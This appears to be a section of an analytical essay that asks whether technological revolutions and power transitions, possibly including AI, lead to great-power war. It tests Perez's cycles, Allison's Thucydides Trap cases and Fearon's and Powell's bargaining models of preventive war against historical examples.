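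Stratechery, a technology newsletter, lists Perez's five starting points for technological revolutions: Arkwright's cotton mill at Cromford in 1771, the Rocket steam locomotive in 1829, Carnegie's steel plant in Pittsburgh in 1875, the Ford Model T in 1908 and Intel's microprocessor in 1971. Since 1771, three conflicts have drawn in every great power on Levy's list. They began in 1792, 1914 and 1939, each within 40 years of one of Perez's dates.

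This is weaker support than it sounds, because the windows cover most of the period. The 40 years after each start add up to 200, but the windows from 1875 and 1908 overlap by seven years, which leaves 193 of the 255 years from 1771 to 2026, or about 76%. Three dates picked at random from that period would all fall inside the windows with a probability of (193/255)³, or about 43%.

Nothing in Perez's theory requires 40 years, so it is worth trying other windows:

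| Years after each start | Share of 1771–2026 covered | World wars inside | Chance that random dates do at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 39% | 1 of 3 | 78% |
| 25 | 49% | 2 of 3 | 49% |
| 31 | 61% | 3 of 3 | 22% |
| 40 | 76% | 3 of 3 | 43% |

The shortest window that includes all three wars is 31 years, which makes it the most favourable choice for the theory. Even so, three random dates would all fall inside the 31-year windows more than a fifth of the time. This illustrative calculation cannot settle whether there is a link, because three wars are too few to reveal any but a very strong one. The three may count as only two, because the Second World War grew partly out of the First. Two random dates would both fall inside the 40-year windows about 57% of the time.

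Levy's full list is a larger sample, with 13 wars between great powers that began from 1771 to 1975. Eleven of them started within 40 years of one of Perez's dates, when chance would give ten. Only four started within 20 years, when chance would give about five. The years soon after a technological revolution do not seem to have been unusually prone to wars between great powers.

Three of the five technological revolutions were followed by a world war within 40 years, but two of them were followed by the same war. The war of 1914 began 39 years after the start of the 1875 revolution and six years after the start of the 1908 one. No world war began within 40 years of the revolutions that started in 1829 and 1971.

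Suppose AI began another technological revolution in 2022, when ChatGPT was released. At the historical rate of 2% a year, the chance of a great-power war within 40 years would be about 55% even if AI had no effect on it. A war in the 2040s would therefore be roughly in line with the historical rate, though many people would see it as proof of the theory.

### The railway age and the computer age

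Railways are the strongest counterexample to the claim that powerful technology brings world war. They changed trade, industry and military planning across Europe, and several great-power wars followed. Three of the five great powers fought in the Crimean War of 1853–56, which killed 217,000 of their soldiers by Levy's figures. The Austro-Prussian War of 1866 killed 34,000 and the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71 killed 180,000. None of these three wars spread to all the great powers, and each killed far fewer people than the Napoleonic Wars, which killed almost 1.9 million.

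A defender could reply that the railways did change the balance of power, since Prussia used them well and came out of these wars at the head of a united Germany. The wars stayed limited partly because Prussia fought its opponents one at a time and made peace quickly. This is a good reply, but it makes the size of the war depend on diplomacy and military skill, which the technology did not determine.

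The cycle theories give incompatible accounts of the railway age. Goldstein counts the Franco-Prussian War as a peak, which fits his pattern. Modelski and Thompson place railways in the wave after a global war, when their theory predicts no new one. Since both theories can count the same forty years as confirmation, the period gives little support to either.

The computer age is a problem for all of these theories so far. No two great powers have fought each other since Intel's microprocessor went on sale in 1971, although computers have transformed both industry and weapons. Modelski and Thompson can answer that their theory does not predict the next global war until about now, and Goldstein can say much the same. The obvious alternative explanation for the peace is nuclear deterrence. If that is right, a pattern from the age of cotton and steam may no longer apply, even if it was once real.

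### How technology changes the ranking of powers

Technology could still lead to war indirectly, by changing which states are strongest. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has studied how these shifts in power happen. The usual explanation is that a country pulls ahead of its rivals by being first in an important new industry, because its firms make large profits before anyone else can compete. Modelski and Thompson's theory is one example.

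Ding thinks this puts too much weight on being first. Wellisz (2024) explains in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book, that the technologies that matter most are general-purpose ones such as electricity, which nearly every industry can use. A country rises by spreading them through its whole economy. A few brilliant laboratories are not enough for this, because firms have to redesign their work and the country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to local needs.

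Ding's best example is the rise of the United States. American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, according to a New Yorker review quoted on the publisher's page for his *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Germany was ahead in much of the chemical industry. But the United States was better at spreading machine tools and standardised production through its factories, and it became the world's largest economy. Japan, by contrast, took the lead in consumer electronics and important parts of the semiconductor industry in the 1980s, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, because computers spread more widely through the American economy.

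This process is slow. The first American power stations opened in the early 1880s, but around 1920 electric motors still supplied only about half of the mechanical power in American factories. If AI spreads as slowly, building the best system a few months before a rival will add little to a country's overall economic strength. Countries' relative economic strength would change over decades, and governments could see it happening. This weakens the premise that AI will quickly shift power between great powers.

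It also changes which country seems likely to gain. According to ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding argues that China is much worse at spreading new technology through its economy than people usually assume. Counts of Chinese patents or leading AI models could therefore exaggerate the threat to America's position. American leaders who judged China by its best laboratories might wrongly fear that it was about to overtake the United States.

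However, a slow change in the ranking can still be dangerous. Germany caught up with Britain over several decades, and they still went to war in 1914. The political scientists A. F. K. Organski and Graham Allison both argue that the approach of a rising power is dangerous even when everyone can see it coming. Ding's theory of how countries rise does not cover when they go to war.

His cases may also be a poor guide to AI. Electricity needed new wiring, new motors and often new buildings, while an AI system can reach millions of existing computers as soon as its owner releases it. More advanced systems might also do some of the engineering needed to adapt AI. AI capabilities are improving very fast, although firms can still take years to change how they operate.

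The larger gap in Ding's account is military power, which can change before the rest of the economy does. The United States had an atomic bomb in 1945 without first spreading nuclear technology through its farms and factories. If AI gave one state a similar advantage in finding submarines or disabling an enemy's communications, its rivals would have far less time to respond than Ding's history suggests.

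## Whether a rising power leads to war with the leading power

Ding's account ends when one country overtakes another. A. F. K. Organski thought great powers were most likely to fight at this point. His 1958 book World Politics introduced power transition theory, which concerns the period when a rising state approaches or overtakes the leading one. Graham Allison later made a simpler version famous as the Thucydides Trap. Both theories give some support to the premise that shifts of power between great powers lead to major war.

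### Power transition theory

In Organski's theory, the leading state sets rules for trade, territory and alliances that suit itself and its friends. While the leading state is far stronger than everyone else, states that dislike the rules have to put up with them. When a large country industrialises, its power grows from within, through its population, its productivity and its government's ability to draw on both, so the leading state can do little short of war to stop it. Once the two are roughly equal, the newcomer has a fair chance of winning a war to change the rules, though it has no reason to fight over them if it is content with them.

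War is therefore most likely when the two states are near parity and the challenger is dissatisfied. The older balance-of-power theory held instead that parity keeps the peace, because neither side can count on winning.

Organski's successors say that parity begins when the challenger has 80% of the leading state's power. Whether China has reached that threshold depends on how one measures power. At market exchange rates, China's economy is roughly two thirds the size of America's, so it has not yet reached parity. After an adjustment for lower prices in China, its economy is already the larger of the two, and parity began well over a decade ago.

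Organski and his student Jacek Kugler tested the theory in The War Ledger (1980). They compared pairs of the strongest states over periods of about twenty years between 1860 and 1975, using national income to measure power. In ten of their twenty cases, the two states were roughly equal and one was overtaking the other, and five of those ten ended in war. None of the other ten did, including six in which the states were roughly equal but neither was overtaking the other.

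If the five cases of war had fallen at random among the twenty, the chance of all five landing in that group of ten would have been less than 2%. But the five cases came from only four wars: the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars. Jack Levy (in DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020, *H-Diplo*) agrees with the political scientist Steve Chan that the first two do not belong in the test, because no state in them was trying to challenge Britain or the global order. That leaves the two world wars, too few to establish a rule. Even on Organski and Kugler's own figures, half of the overtakings happened without war.

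The theory is also unclear about who attacks and when. In 1958 Organski expected the challenger to attack before it had caught up. His test with Kugler pointed to an attack after the challenger had overtaken the leading state, and in 2000 their successors reported that the danger rises before the overtaking and falls after it. Levy doubts Organski's 1958 version, since a state that is growing stronger would do better to wait. The leading state, however, has an incentive to fight a preventive war before it loses its advantage.

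Patrick Rhamey, who defends the theory in the same forum, replies that the timing is not part of its core claim, which is only that parity makes war more likely. He says that later studies have consistently confirmed this claim. But many of those studies look at weaker states, because there have been so few transitions between leading powers. The timing also matters a great deal to a government that wants to know whether the worst of the danger has passed.

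Dissatisfaction is even harder to measure. Researchers have compared a state's alliances with those of the leading state and looked at the interest the state pays on its debts, but neither measure is generally accepted. Most tests leave dissatisfaction out. Without an agreed measure, a theorist can explain away any peaceful transition by deciding afterwards that the challenger must have been satisfied. Chan also questions the assumption that the leading state is always content with the rules. He thinks the United States has often tried to change the international order while China has mostly accepted it. Levy finds the argument powerful but expects scholars to dispute the part about China.

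Robert Gilpin gave a fuller account of why such wars happen in War and Change in World Politics (1981). A leading state must pay for the order it runs, including its armed forces and its support for allies. These costs tend to grow faster than its income, while its technology spreads to its rivals. The rules still favour the old leader, though it is no longer much stronger than the others. Gilpin thought this mismatch had usually ended in a "hegemonic war", a war to decide who leads, after which the winner wrote new rules. But a leading state can also raise more revenue or give up commitments it cannot afford, so his theory does not make war inevitable. Levy admires the book but notes that it never led to a sustained series of tests.

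### Allison's sixteen cases

Thucydides, an Athenian general, wrote a history of the war between Athens and Sparta in the fifth century BC. He blamed the war on the rise of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta. Allison, a political scientist at Harvard University, named Thucydides's Trap after that passage. His team looked for every case since about 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a major ruling power. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists sixteen cases, twelve of which ended in war.

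The team found these cases by reading general histories for rivalries that historians describe as contests between rising and ruling powers. Where historians disagreed, it relied on The New Cambridge Modern History, according to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*. The team counted a conflict as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people a year, a threshold far below what people mean by a world war. The twelve wars range from the naval wars between England and the Dutch Republic to the Second World War. Even a perfect count would therefore give the chance of some war between two rivals, not of a world war.

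Allison does not think war between the United States and China is inevitable. He says both countries can avoid it through "painful adaptations and adjustments", according to the Carnegie Council's *Graham Allison on "Destined for War"* (2017). In a 2015 essay in The Atlantic, he wrote that leaders who let the two countries drift into war could not hide behind "a cloak of inevitability", since four of the sixteen rivalries had stayed peaceful (quoted in the Progressive Policy Institute's *The Thucydides Trap, Updated*, 2016). But he also wrote in the essay that, judging by the historical record, war is "more likely than not".

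Twelve of sixteen is 75%, but such a small number of cases leaves a wide margin of error. One standard way to calculate it is the 95% Wilson interval. Its ends are the two values of the true rate p that satisfy

|0.75 − p| = 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/16),

which are about 51% and 90%. If the sixteen cases were a random sample of independent rivalries, they would just about support "more likely than not". They are not a random sample, though, and they are not independent either. The Second World War counts twice, once for Germany's rise and once for Japan's.

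Even a reliable 75% would not show that a rising power makes war more likely, because we would also need to know how often great powers fought when neither was overtaking the other. Great powers fought often, as Levy's list of their wars shows. The 75% also covers the whole length of a rivalry. Over fifty years, it works out at about 2.7% a year, which is high for one pair of states but far too low to make war within a decade nearly certain.

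Both cases since 1945 ended without war. If the true rate of war were still 75%, two peaceful outcomes in a row would happen only about 6% of the time. But one case, a reunified Germany against Britain and France from the 1990s onwards, is a weak test because all three were NATO allies and Germany chose not to build armed forces to match its economy. The other, the Cold War between the United States and the Soviet Union, is much closer to the present rivalry with China. According to the case file, most historians credit the fear of nuclear destruction for that peace.

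None of the sixteen cases involves a shift of power as fast as some people expect from AI. The closest is probably the rivalry between Spain and Portugal. Portugal led the world in exploration until 1492, when Columbus's voyage gave Spain a claim to lands across the Atlantic and changed the balance "almost overnight", as the Belfer Center puts it. Two years later, the two countries agreed to divide the new lands along a line through the ocean. Neither could easily afford a war, and both monarchs needed the approval of the pope, who had proposed an earlier version of the line. This is only one case, and no one today has the pope's authority over both sides, but it suggests that a sudden shift need not lead to war.

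### The dispute over the cases

Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, argues that Allison's method exaggerates the danger. He compares it to finding the most aggressive people in a bar, counting how many of them fight, and drawing conclusions about any two strong people. Allison's team chose states that were already rivals, so the list would leave out a country that grew rich without challenging the leading power. Hanania gives Japan after the Second World War as an example. He also asks why Germany's rise in the 1990s counts as a transition when America's replacement of France in Indochina does not.

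Allison's team replies that selection bias does not arise because it tried to collect every case rather than a sample. That reply depends on a clear definition of a case, but the team admits that it has no agreed measure of power, and its website lists fourteen more candidates. Only seven of those ended in war, so including them all would bring the total to 19 wars in 30 cases. Historians are also more likely to write about a rivalry that ended in war than about one that faded away, so a search through history books may miss peaceful cases.

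Hanania's other main objection is that Allison leaves out almost everything else that affects whether states fight. The past 500 years have brought nuclear weapons, far greater wealth, and satellites that make it easier to judge a rival's strength. With the candidates added, one of the seven cases since the mid-twentieth century led to war. That is a large drop, although seven cases are very few, and some may be as weak as the German one.

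In his book, Allison answers "Agreed" to the complaint that sixteen cases are too few for social scientists to draw general conclusions from. He explains that his aim was exploratory and that he was offering neither "iron laws" nor material for statistical tests. That is a reasonable defence of the case studies, but if the cases are unsuitable for statistics, they cannot support the claim that the record makes war more likely than not.

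Graduate students and faculty at New York University repeated the project with the same definitions and the same histories, and published the results online in 2025. They found 21 cases, while Allison's team had found 16, which shows how much the selection of cases depends on judgement. They then removed three cases that they considered mainly dynastic or religious, and report that 12 of the remaining 18 ended in war. The same exclusions left Allison's list with 10 wars in 14 cases. These exclusions are debatable too, because the group kept the long struggle between the Catholic Habsburgs and the Muslim Ottomans, which could also be considered religious.

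| Set of cases | Wars | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allison's case file | 12 of 16 | 75% | 51–90% |
| Case file without dynastic and religious cases | 10 of 14 | 71% | 45–88% |
| NYU's cases after exclusions | 12 of 18 | 67% | 44–84% |
| Case file plus fourteen candidates | 19 of 30 | 63% | 46–78% |
| Hanania's count since about 1950 | 1 of 7 | 14% | 3–51% |

All the sets that go back to about 1500 suggest that war was common, but only Allison's original list has an interval entirely above 50%, and only just. The NYU group found no war in the two most recent cases on its list. It expects a conflict between the United States and China to take the form of economic pressure, cyber operations or at worst a proxy war. Two cases are weak evidence for this forecast, though it may prove right.

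Chan and Levy focus more on which countries were rising and which were ruling. Allison treats the First World War mainly as a struggle between Germany and Britain. But their naval race was largely over by 1912, and the German government was more afraid of Russia, whose army was expected to be three times the size of Germany's by 1917. Germany was therefore rising relative to Britain but declining relative to Russia. Allison's case file mentions both rivalries, but Levy thinks the one with Russia was more important, so a reader who applies the idea of the trap to 1914 could focus on the wrong country.

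Chan also identifies many great-power wars that happened without a power transition. Some transitions have been peaceful, so a transition is neither necessary nor sufficient for war. Levy points out that it could still make war much more likely. Drunk driving likewise makes a crash more likely, even though many drunk drivers get home safely and many sober drivers crash.

Most of the cases are European, and David Kang and Xinru Ma object in Power Transitions (2018) that East Asia had a different history. China was much stronger than its neighbours for centuries, and they argue that its dynasties fell mainly because of problems at home. When Japan invaded Korea in 1592 and ended up fighting China, Japan was much weaker. The Manchu conquest of China in the seventeenth century looks like an exception, although Chinese rebels had already taken the capital and brought down the Ming dynasty. This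 history is a good reason not to treat Europe's record as a universal law. But it's a less useful guide to the present, because the United States, Japan and India do not accept China's superiority as many of its neighbours once did.

Chan worries that talk of a trap could make war more likely if leaders come to see every dispute as part of an unavoidable struggle. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Is US War With China Inevitable?*, Xi Jinping asked Donald Trump at a meeting whether their countries could overcome the "so-called 'Thucydides Trap'". Xi was arguing for better relations, so leaders can also use the phrase as a warning.

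### How Britain gave way to the United States

The American economy overtook Britain's in the 1870s. In 1895 the two countries came close to a serious quarrel when the United States insisted on arbitration of a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana. Fear of war caused a panic on the New York Stock Exchange. The following January Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, told his finance minister that a war with America in the near future had become "something more than a possibility".

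Britain repeatedly gave way to the United States. It accepted arbitration of its territorial dispute with Venezuela. The tribunal awarded it most of the land, but by accepting arbitration Britain conceded that the United States had a say in such disputes. In 1901 it gave up its treaty right to share control of any canal through Central America. In 1903 the British member of a tribunal on the Alaskan border sided with the Americans against Canada. Britain also backed down over fishing rights. The historian Anne Orde, quoted by the Belfer Center, writes that the United States "made no return" for these concessions.

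The navy made a similar adjustment. Britain's rule was to keep as many battleships as the next two naval powers combined, but the Admiralty quietly left the United States out of the count. Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of the navy, wrote in 1901 that the Americans could easily afford a larger fleet than Britain's and that he would never quarrel with them if he could avoid it. By 1904 Britain's most senior admiral thought a war with the United States would end in "overwhelming and humiliating defeat" and that preparing for it was a waste of time.

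Salisbury regretted that Britain had not intervened in the American Civil War, when it could have reduced the power of the United States to "manageable proportions". That would have been a preventive war. Forty years later Britain no longer had the chance, so its restraint around 1900 came partly from weakness and partly from good judgement.

Britain could accept the concessions because they concerned places far from home and because it had more urgent problems elsewhere. Selborne was determined to avoid a quarrel with the United States, but in 1902 he was convinced that Germany was building its navy for a war with Britain, and he was preparing to fight it. The United States was the stronger of the two, so the challenger's strength cannot explain the difference. Germany was close by and might have come to control the coast opposite Britain. Britain could also turn to France and Russia for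 help against Germany, but it had no potential allies in the Americas against the United States.

Power transition theorists say the peace between Britain and the United States fits their theory, because the United States was satisfied with the existing order and only wanted a larger share of it. British investors made good profits in America, and the two countries had similar institutions. This is plausible, but the United States showed little sign of satisfaction in 1895. The claim would be more convincing if someone had measured American satisfaction before the outcome was known.

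The United States and China share some of these conditions. An ocean separates them, they trade a great deal, and each has good reason to expect disaster from a full-scale war, as the British admiral did in 1904. But the United States has no rival more threatening than China to push it towards a settlement. Its allies in the Asia-Pacific, including Japan, South Korea and Australia, make resistance more practical and mean it would lose more by making concessions. The two countries also have very different political systems and trust each other much less than Britain and the United States did after 1903.

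Chan recommends that the United States follow a policy much like Britain's, accepting Chinese claims in the South and East China Seas and reducing its support for Taiwan. The United States would be giving up much more than Britain did in Alaska or Panama. Taiwan is a democracy of about 23 million people and makes most of the advanced chips that AI depends on. A smaller settlement might still be possible, such as the compromise over Taiwan that Westad suggests.

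## Why a state may attack before it falls behind

A state fights a preventive war to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, as Salisbury wished Britain had done during the American Civil War. Such wars are puzzling because war destroys lives and wealth, so two states that can foresee roughly how a war would end should both do better by agreeing on a similar result without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what prevents that agreement.

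### Why states don't simply make a deal

In Fearon's example, two people can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. If they fight instead, it costs each of them $20, and each has an even chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average ($50 minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

The same reasoning applies to states. Let p be state A's chance of winning a war against state B, and let a and b be the harm the war would do to A and B, measured as shares of the prize. Both states prefer peace if A's share of the prize is between p − a and p + b. This range exists even if A is almost certain to win, because B can give up most of what it would lose anyway and spare both sides the harm of fighting. So we can't fully explain a war by saying that a government expected to gain more than it lost, or that no world government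 existed to stop it.

States may fight over a prize because it is hard to divide. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Fearon accepted this as a possible explanation for war but doubted that it mattered much, since states can usually add money or other concessions to a deal. Powell (2006) rejected it, because two states could draw lots for a throne, with the same odds as a war, and avoid the fighting. The real obstacle to such a deal is that the loser might not accept the result.

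One of Fearon's two main explanations for war is that states have private information and a reason to mislead each other about it. If both people in his example are sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. Rational leaders who disagreed this much would want to compare evidence, but a state that reveals its plans may lose the advantage they give it, and its rival has little reason to believe boasts. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his own side had about a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence, but it could not prove its strength without revealing how it planned to win. Russia refused to make real compromises, and Japan attacked.

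The other explanation is the commitment problem, which can lead to war even without secrets or misunderstandings. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength to demand more, because no court would enforce the promise. A declining state may therefore prefer war now to the peace it would have to accept later, even if it never expects the rising state to attack. Fearon gives the Gulf War of 1991 as an example. Iraq was not going to invade the United States, but controlling more of the world's oil would have strengthened its bargaining position.

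### A worked example

Suppose a prize is worth 1 in each of two periods. A declining state would win a war now with a probability of 0.7, and a war in the second period with a probability of q. War costs it 0.1, and the winner takes the prize for all the time that remains. If the declining state fights now, it can expect

0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3.

If it waits, the most it can get in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1, because the rising state might give up everything for the time being to avoid a war. In the second period the rising state will leave it just enough to make war not worth fighting, which is q − 0.1. The declining state therefore attacks if

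1 + (q − 0.1) < 1.3, or q < 0.4.

A modest decline is not enough to cause war. If q is 0.5, the rising state can keep the peace by giving up at least 90% of the prize in the first period to compensate the declining state for its later losses.

If the damage from war is 1 instead of 0.1, fighting is worth only 0.4 to the declining state, while waiting is worth up to 1 even if the rising state later takes everything. So the declining state waits, however steep its decline. In this example, any damage of 0.4 or more has that effect. Below 0.4, the amount of damage makes no difference, because a less damaging war also lets the declining state demand better terms later.

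The result also depends on which state makes the final offer in the second period. If the declining state could make it, and its rival would also lose 0.1 from war, the declining state would keep q + 0.1 and attack only if q were below 0.2.

Powell states the general condition. Bargaining breaks down if, between one round and the next, the amount that the rising state could secure by fighting grows by more than a war would waste. If both states care enough about the future, this becomes

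Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that war would destroy. If war destroyed 10% of the prize, a shift of just over 11 percentage points would be enough. If it destroyed a third, the shift would have to exceed 50 points. If it destroyed half or more, no shift could be large enough, since a probability cannot rise by more than 100 points.

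The shift also has to be fast, because the condition applies to each round of bargaining. If war would destroy 10% of the prize, a single shift of 12 percentage points meets the condition, but six separate shifts of 2 points do not. The rising state can compensate its rival for each small loss as it happens.

Fearon's version is more pessimistic because the losses from war occur once, while the new terms last forever. A very patient government would then fight over even a small shift in power. His version seems to suit a war that destroys a few divisions, while Powell's seems to suit one that permanently ruins cities and industries. But Fearon also finds that a rising state may gain by giving up some of the sources of its new strength, if this prevents an attack.

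Preventive war differs from pre-emptive war, in which a state attacks because it thinks it is about to be attacked. Fearon compares pre-emption to the problem of two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose a state wins 65% of the time if it strikes first and 35% of the time if it strikes second. If each side would lose 0.1 of the value in dispute by fighting, the advantage of striking first (0.3) exceeds their combined loss (0.2), and no peaceful split is stable. Fearon doubts that this has often been enough to cause a war, since the European powers had lived at peace for years with the weapons they had in July 1914. He thinks a first-strike advantage mostly makes other disputes harder to settle.

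### When leaders believe that war is coming

In the example so far, the declining state fears a bad peace. Its leaders may also believe that war will come whatever they do, which would change how they weigh an attack.

Take the same numbers, and suppose that the declining state holds a 0.7 share of the prize now. If its leaders expect to keep that share in peace, waiting is worth 1.4 and fighting 1.3, so they leave the rival alone. But if they are sure that war will come in the second period, waiting is worth only 0.7 + (q − 0.1). Attacking now is better if

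0.7 + (q − 0.1) < 1.3, or q < 0.7.

Their chance of winning now is 0.7, so any decline at all is enough to make them attack.

The cost of war no longer deters them either. If war costs 1, attacking now is worth 0.4 and waiting is worth 0.7 + (q − 1), so attacking is still better whenever q is below 0.7. Leaders who expect to pay the price of war in any case see no saving in putting it off. (In real life a later war is better for everyone who gets to live in the meantime, which the example leaves out.)

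Leaders have less reason to attack early if they think war is likely rather than certain. The more harmful the war would be, the surer they must be that it is coming before an early attack makes sense. Suppose that a state's chance of winning will fall from 0.7 to 0.6, and that it will keep a 0.7 share of what is in dispute if war does not come. If war would do the state harm equal to a tenth of the value of everything in dispute, attacking now is better once its leaders put the chance of a later war above 50%. If the harm would equal the full value, they would have to be about 91% sure.

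The belief that war is inevitable can therefore help to cause it. Levy's *Preventive War* gives the example of Israel's invasion of the Sinai in 1956. When Egypt bought arms from Czechoslovakia in 1955, Israeli leaders already believed that a "second round" of war was inevitable, and they had failed to get arms from France or the United States. The belief and the lack of arms gave them a stronger incentive to attack. But Levy thinks other conditions were necessary too, and he cannot think of any war for which the preventive motive was enough by itself. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, went much further and held that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

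### Germany in July 1914

Germany's army leaders reasoned much like the declining state in the example. In May 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told his Austrian counterpart that waiting would reduce their chances, because Germany could not compete with Russia's manpower. A few weeks later he told Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign minister, that Russia would finish arming in two or three years. He saw no alternative to fighting a preventive war while Germany could still more or less win it, according to *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war*.

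The historian Ivo Nikolai Lambi writes that the German army had advocated a preventive war since 1912 and saw 1914 as its opportunity. It thought that its artillery and rifles were better than those of Russia and France, and that poor morale had weakened the French army. On 29 July, in *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, Moltke (1914) pressed Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg to mobilise against Russia, and accepted that this would probably bring in France. The memorandum's editors say he regarded a two-front war as inevitable.

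That belief was much older than the crisis. Within a few years of the Franco-Prussian War, Moltke's uncle, who led the general staff until 1888, thought a war against both France and Russia was inevitable, according to 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*. Germany then stayed at peace with both countries for almost forty years, so the belief does not always lead to war soon. This fits the example quite well, because leaders who expect a war benefit from attacking early only if their chances are getting worse, and Germany's position deteriorated only from the 1890s. The generals also did not make the final decision. Otto von Bismarck, chancellor until 1890, compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death".

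Historians disagree about how much fear of decline contributed to the First World War. Fritz Fischer argued that Germany wanted the war to dominate Europe. If he was right, fear of Russia may have influenced when Germany went to war more than whether it did.

According to an H-Diplo/ISSF forum, Marc Trachtenberg accepts that Germany fought a preventive war but finds similar thinking among Russian and French leaders. The preventive motive alone therefore cannot make Germany mainly responsible. Some of these leaders were probably wrong to think their side was falling behind, since the two alliances could not both be losing ground to each other. *Guilt or Responsibility*, a review of a century of debate, describes how many historians have moved away from blaming a single government, and some now give Serbia, Russia, France and Britain a larger part in the crisis.

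Van Evera puts much of the blame on a "cult of the offensive". Soldiers and civilians across Europe assumed that the attacker had the advantage, and trench warfare soon proved them wrong. This mistake could have made an early war look much more attractive than it was. If the state in the bargaining example put its chance of winning now at 0.5 instead of 0.7, it would expect 0.9 from fighting and could get at least 1 by waiting, so the rising state could always offer it enough to prevent an attack.

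Fearon argues that bluffing also played a part. On 21 July Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but Jagow had written three days earlier that there was certain to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Bethmann Hollweg hid how strongly Germany supported Austria-Hungary because he did not want to look like the aggressor, so the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning to Germany until 29 July.

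Jagow's remark suggests that he hoped Russia would back down and so did not think a general war was inevitable. The generals and the civilians may therefore have taken the same risk for different reasons. Fear of decline very probably made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, but the evidence does not show that it would have led to war without the assassination and the bluffing that followed.

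### When a rival's programme is secret

Other states could see Russia's army growing, and Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that such visibility should prevent war. They attribute most large, rapid shifts of power to military investment, which a government chooses, rather than to economic growth. The threat of a preventive war deters this investment when other states can see it. A government that can hide it may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

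A new weapon also takes time to change the odds of winning a war. A rival can attack during this delay, as a reply to Debs and Monteiro explains on Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics.

The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 is their main example. The Bush administration wrongly believed that Saddam Hussein had a nuclear programme. Such mistakes may be hard to avoid. If preventive attacks work well, fear of them will stop most governments from arming in secret, so an attack based on suspicion is more likely to hit a country that is not doing so.

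The classic commitment problem can help explain preventive war, although Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* concludes that it cannot. Germany could see Russia's army expanding before 1914, and the risk of a German attack did not stop the expansion. Part of Russia's strength also came from its population and economic growth, which it could hardly have given up. The article finds the theory reassuring about the risk of an American preventive war against China, because China already has nuclear weapons, which are one of the easiest ways to gain a great deal of power quickly. The theory would be less reassuring if another technology, such as advanced AI, could shift power as fast.

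### Which declining states attack

Instead of attacking, a declining state can usually look for allies, build more weapons or revive its economy, but a fast decline leaves less time for any of these. According to Levy, the political scientist Dale Copeland thinks the number of great powers matters too. When there are several, a declining state is more likely to find allies who will help it deter the rising state later. It also has more reason to fear a war now, because a third power could take advantage of its losses. With only two leading powers, both restraints are weaker.

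Copeland's argument implies that a rivalry between the United States and China is more dangerous if the two are far ahead of everyone else. Westad thinks the number of competing powers today is itself dangerous. Both could be right, since having several powers can make a crisis harder to manage but a deliberate preventive war less attractive.

Copeland also studied Japan's attack on the United States in 1941. Japanese leaders expected other countries' trade restrictions to cut off their raw materials and weaken Japan economically and militarily, and they chose a desperate war as the lesser evil. Weaker states rarely attack a stronger rival whose advantage is growing, and Levy treats Japan as an important exception. Psychological research suggests that people take greater risks when they face losses, so the government of a declining state may go to war even when it is likely to lose.

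### Attacks made and attacks rejected

Since 1945, governments have thought most seriously about preventive attack when a rival was about to get nuclear weapons. The table compares attacks they carried out with others they considered and rejected.

| Target | Who considered an attack | Decision | Could the target retaliate with nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, late 1940s | United States | Rejected | Not before its first test in August 1949 |
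| China, 1963–64 | United States | Rejected | Not before its first test in October 1964 |
| China, 1969 | Soviet Union | Rejected | Yes, with a small arsenal |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel | Attacked | No |
| Iraq, 2003 | United States | Attacked | No |
| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Israel and the United States | Attacked | No |

No government in the table attacked a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. But the United States also did not attack the Soviet Union before it had nuclear weapons in August 1949, or China before it had them in October 1964, so fear of nuclear retaliation cannot explain all of the restraint. Six well-known cases are far too few to show how often governments choose to attack.

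Israel's attack on Iraq in 1981 was a single air raid on a reactor, and an attacker loses far less in a raid than in a war if the target cannot hit back hard. Levy points out that the benefit may also be small if the target can rebuild within a few years. Iraq continued its nuclear work in secret after 1981. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and were at war with Iran again in 2026, so the first attack had evidently not ended the conflict. The 2003 invasion of Iraq removed the government, but American troops then stayed for more than eight years.

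In the late 1940s some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union while only the United States had the atomic bomb. But the American arsenal was small, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response. President Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950. Public opinion may also have mattered. The strategist Bernard Brodie, whom Levy quotes, thought Americans would support really bold action only out of great anger or great fright, and that a rival's growing strength would not frighten them enough.

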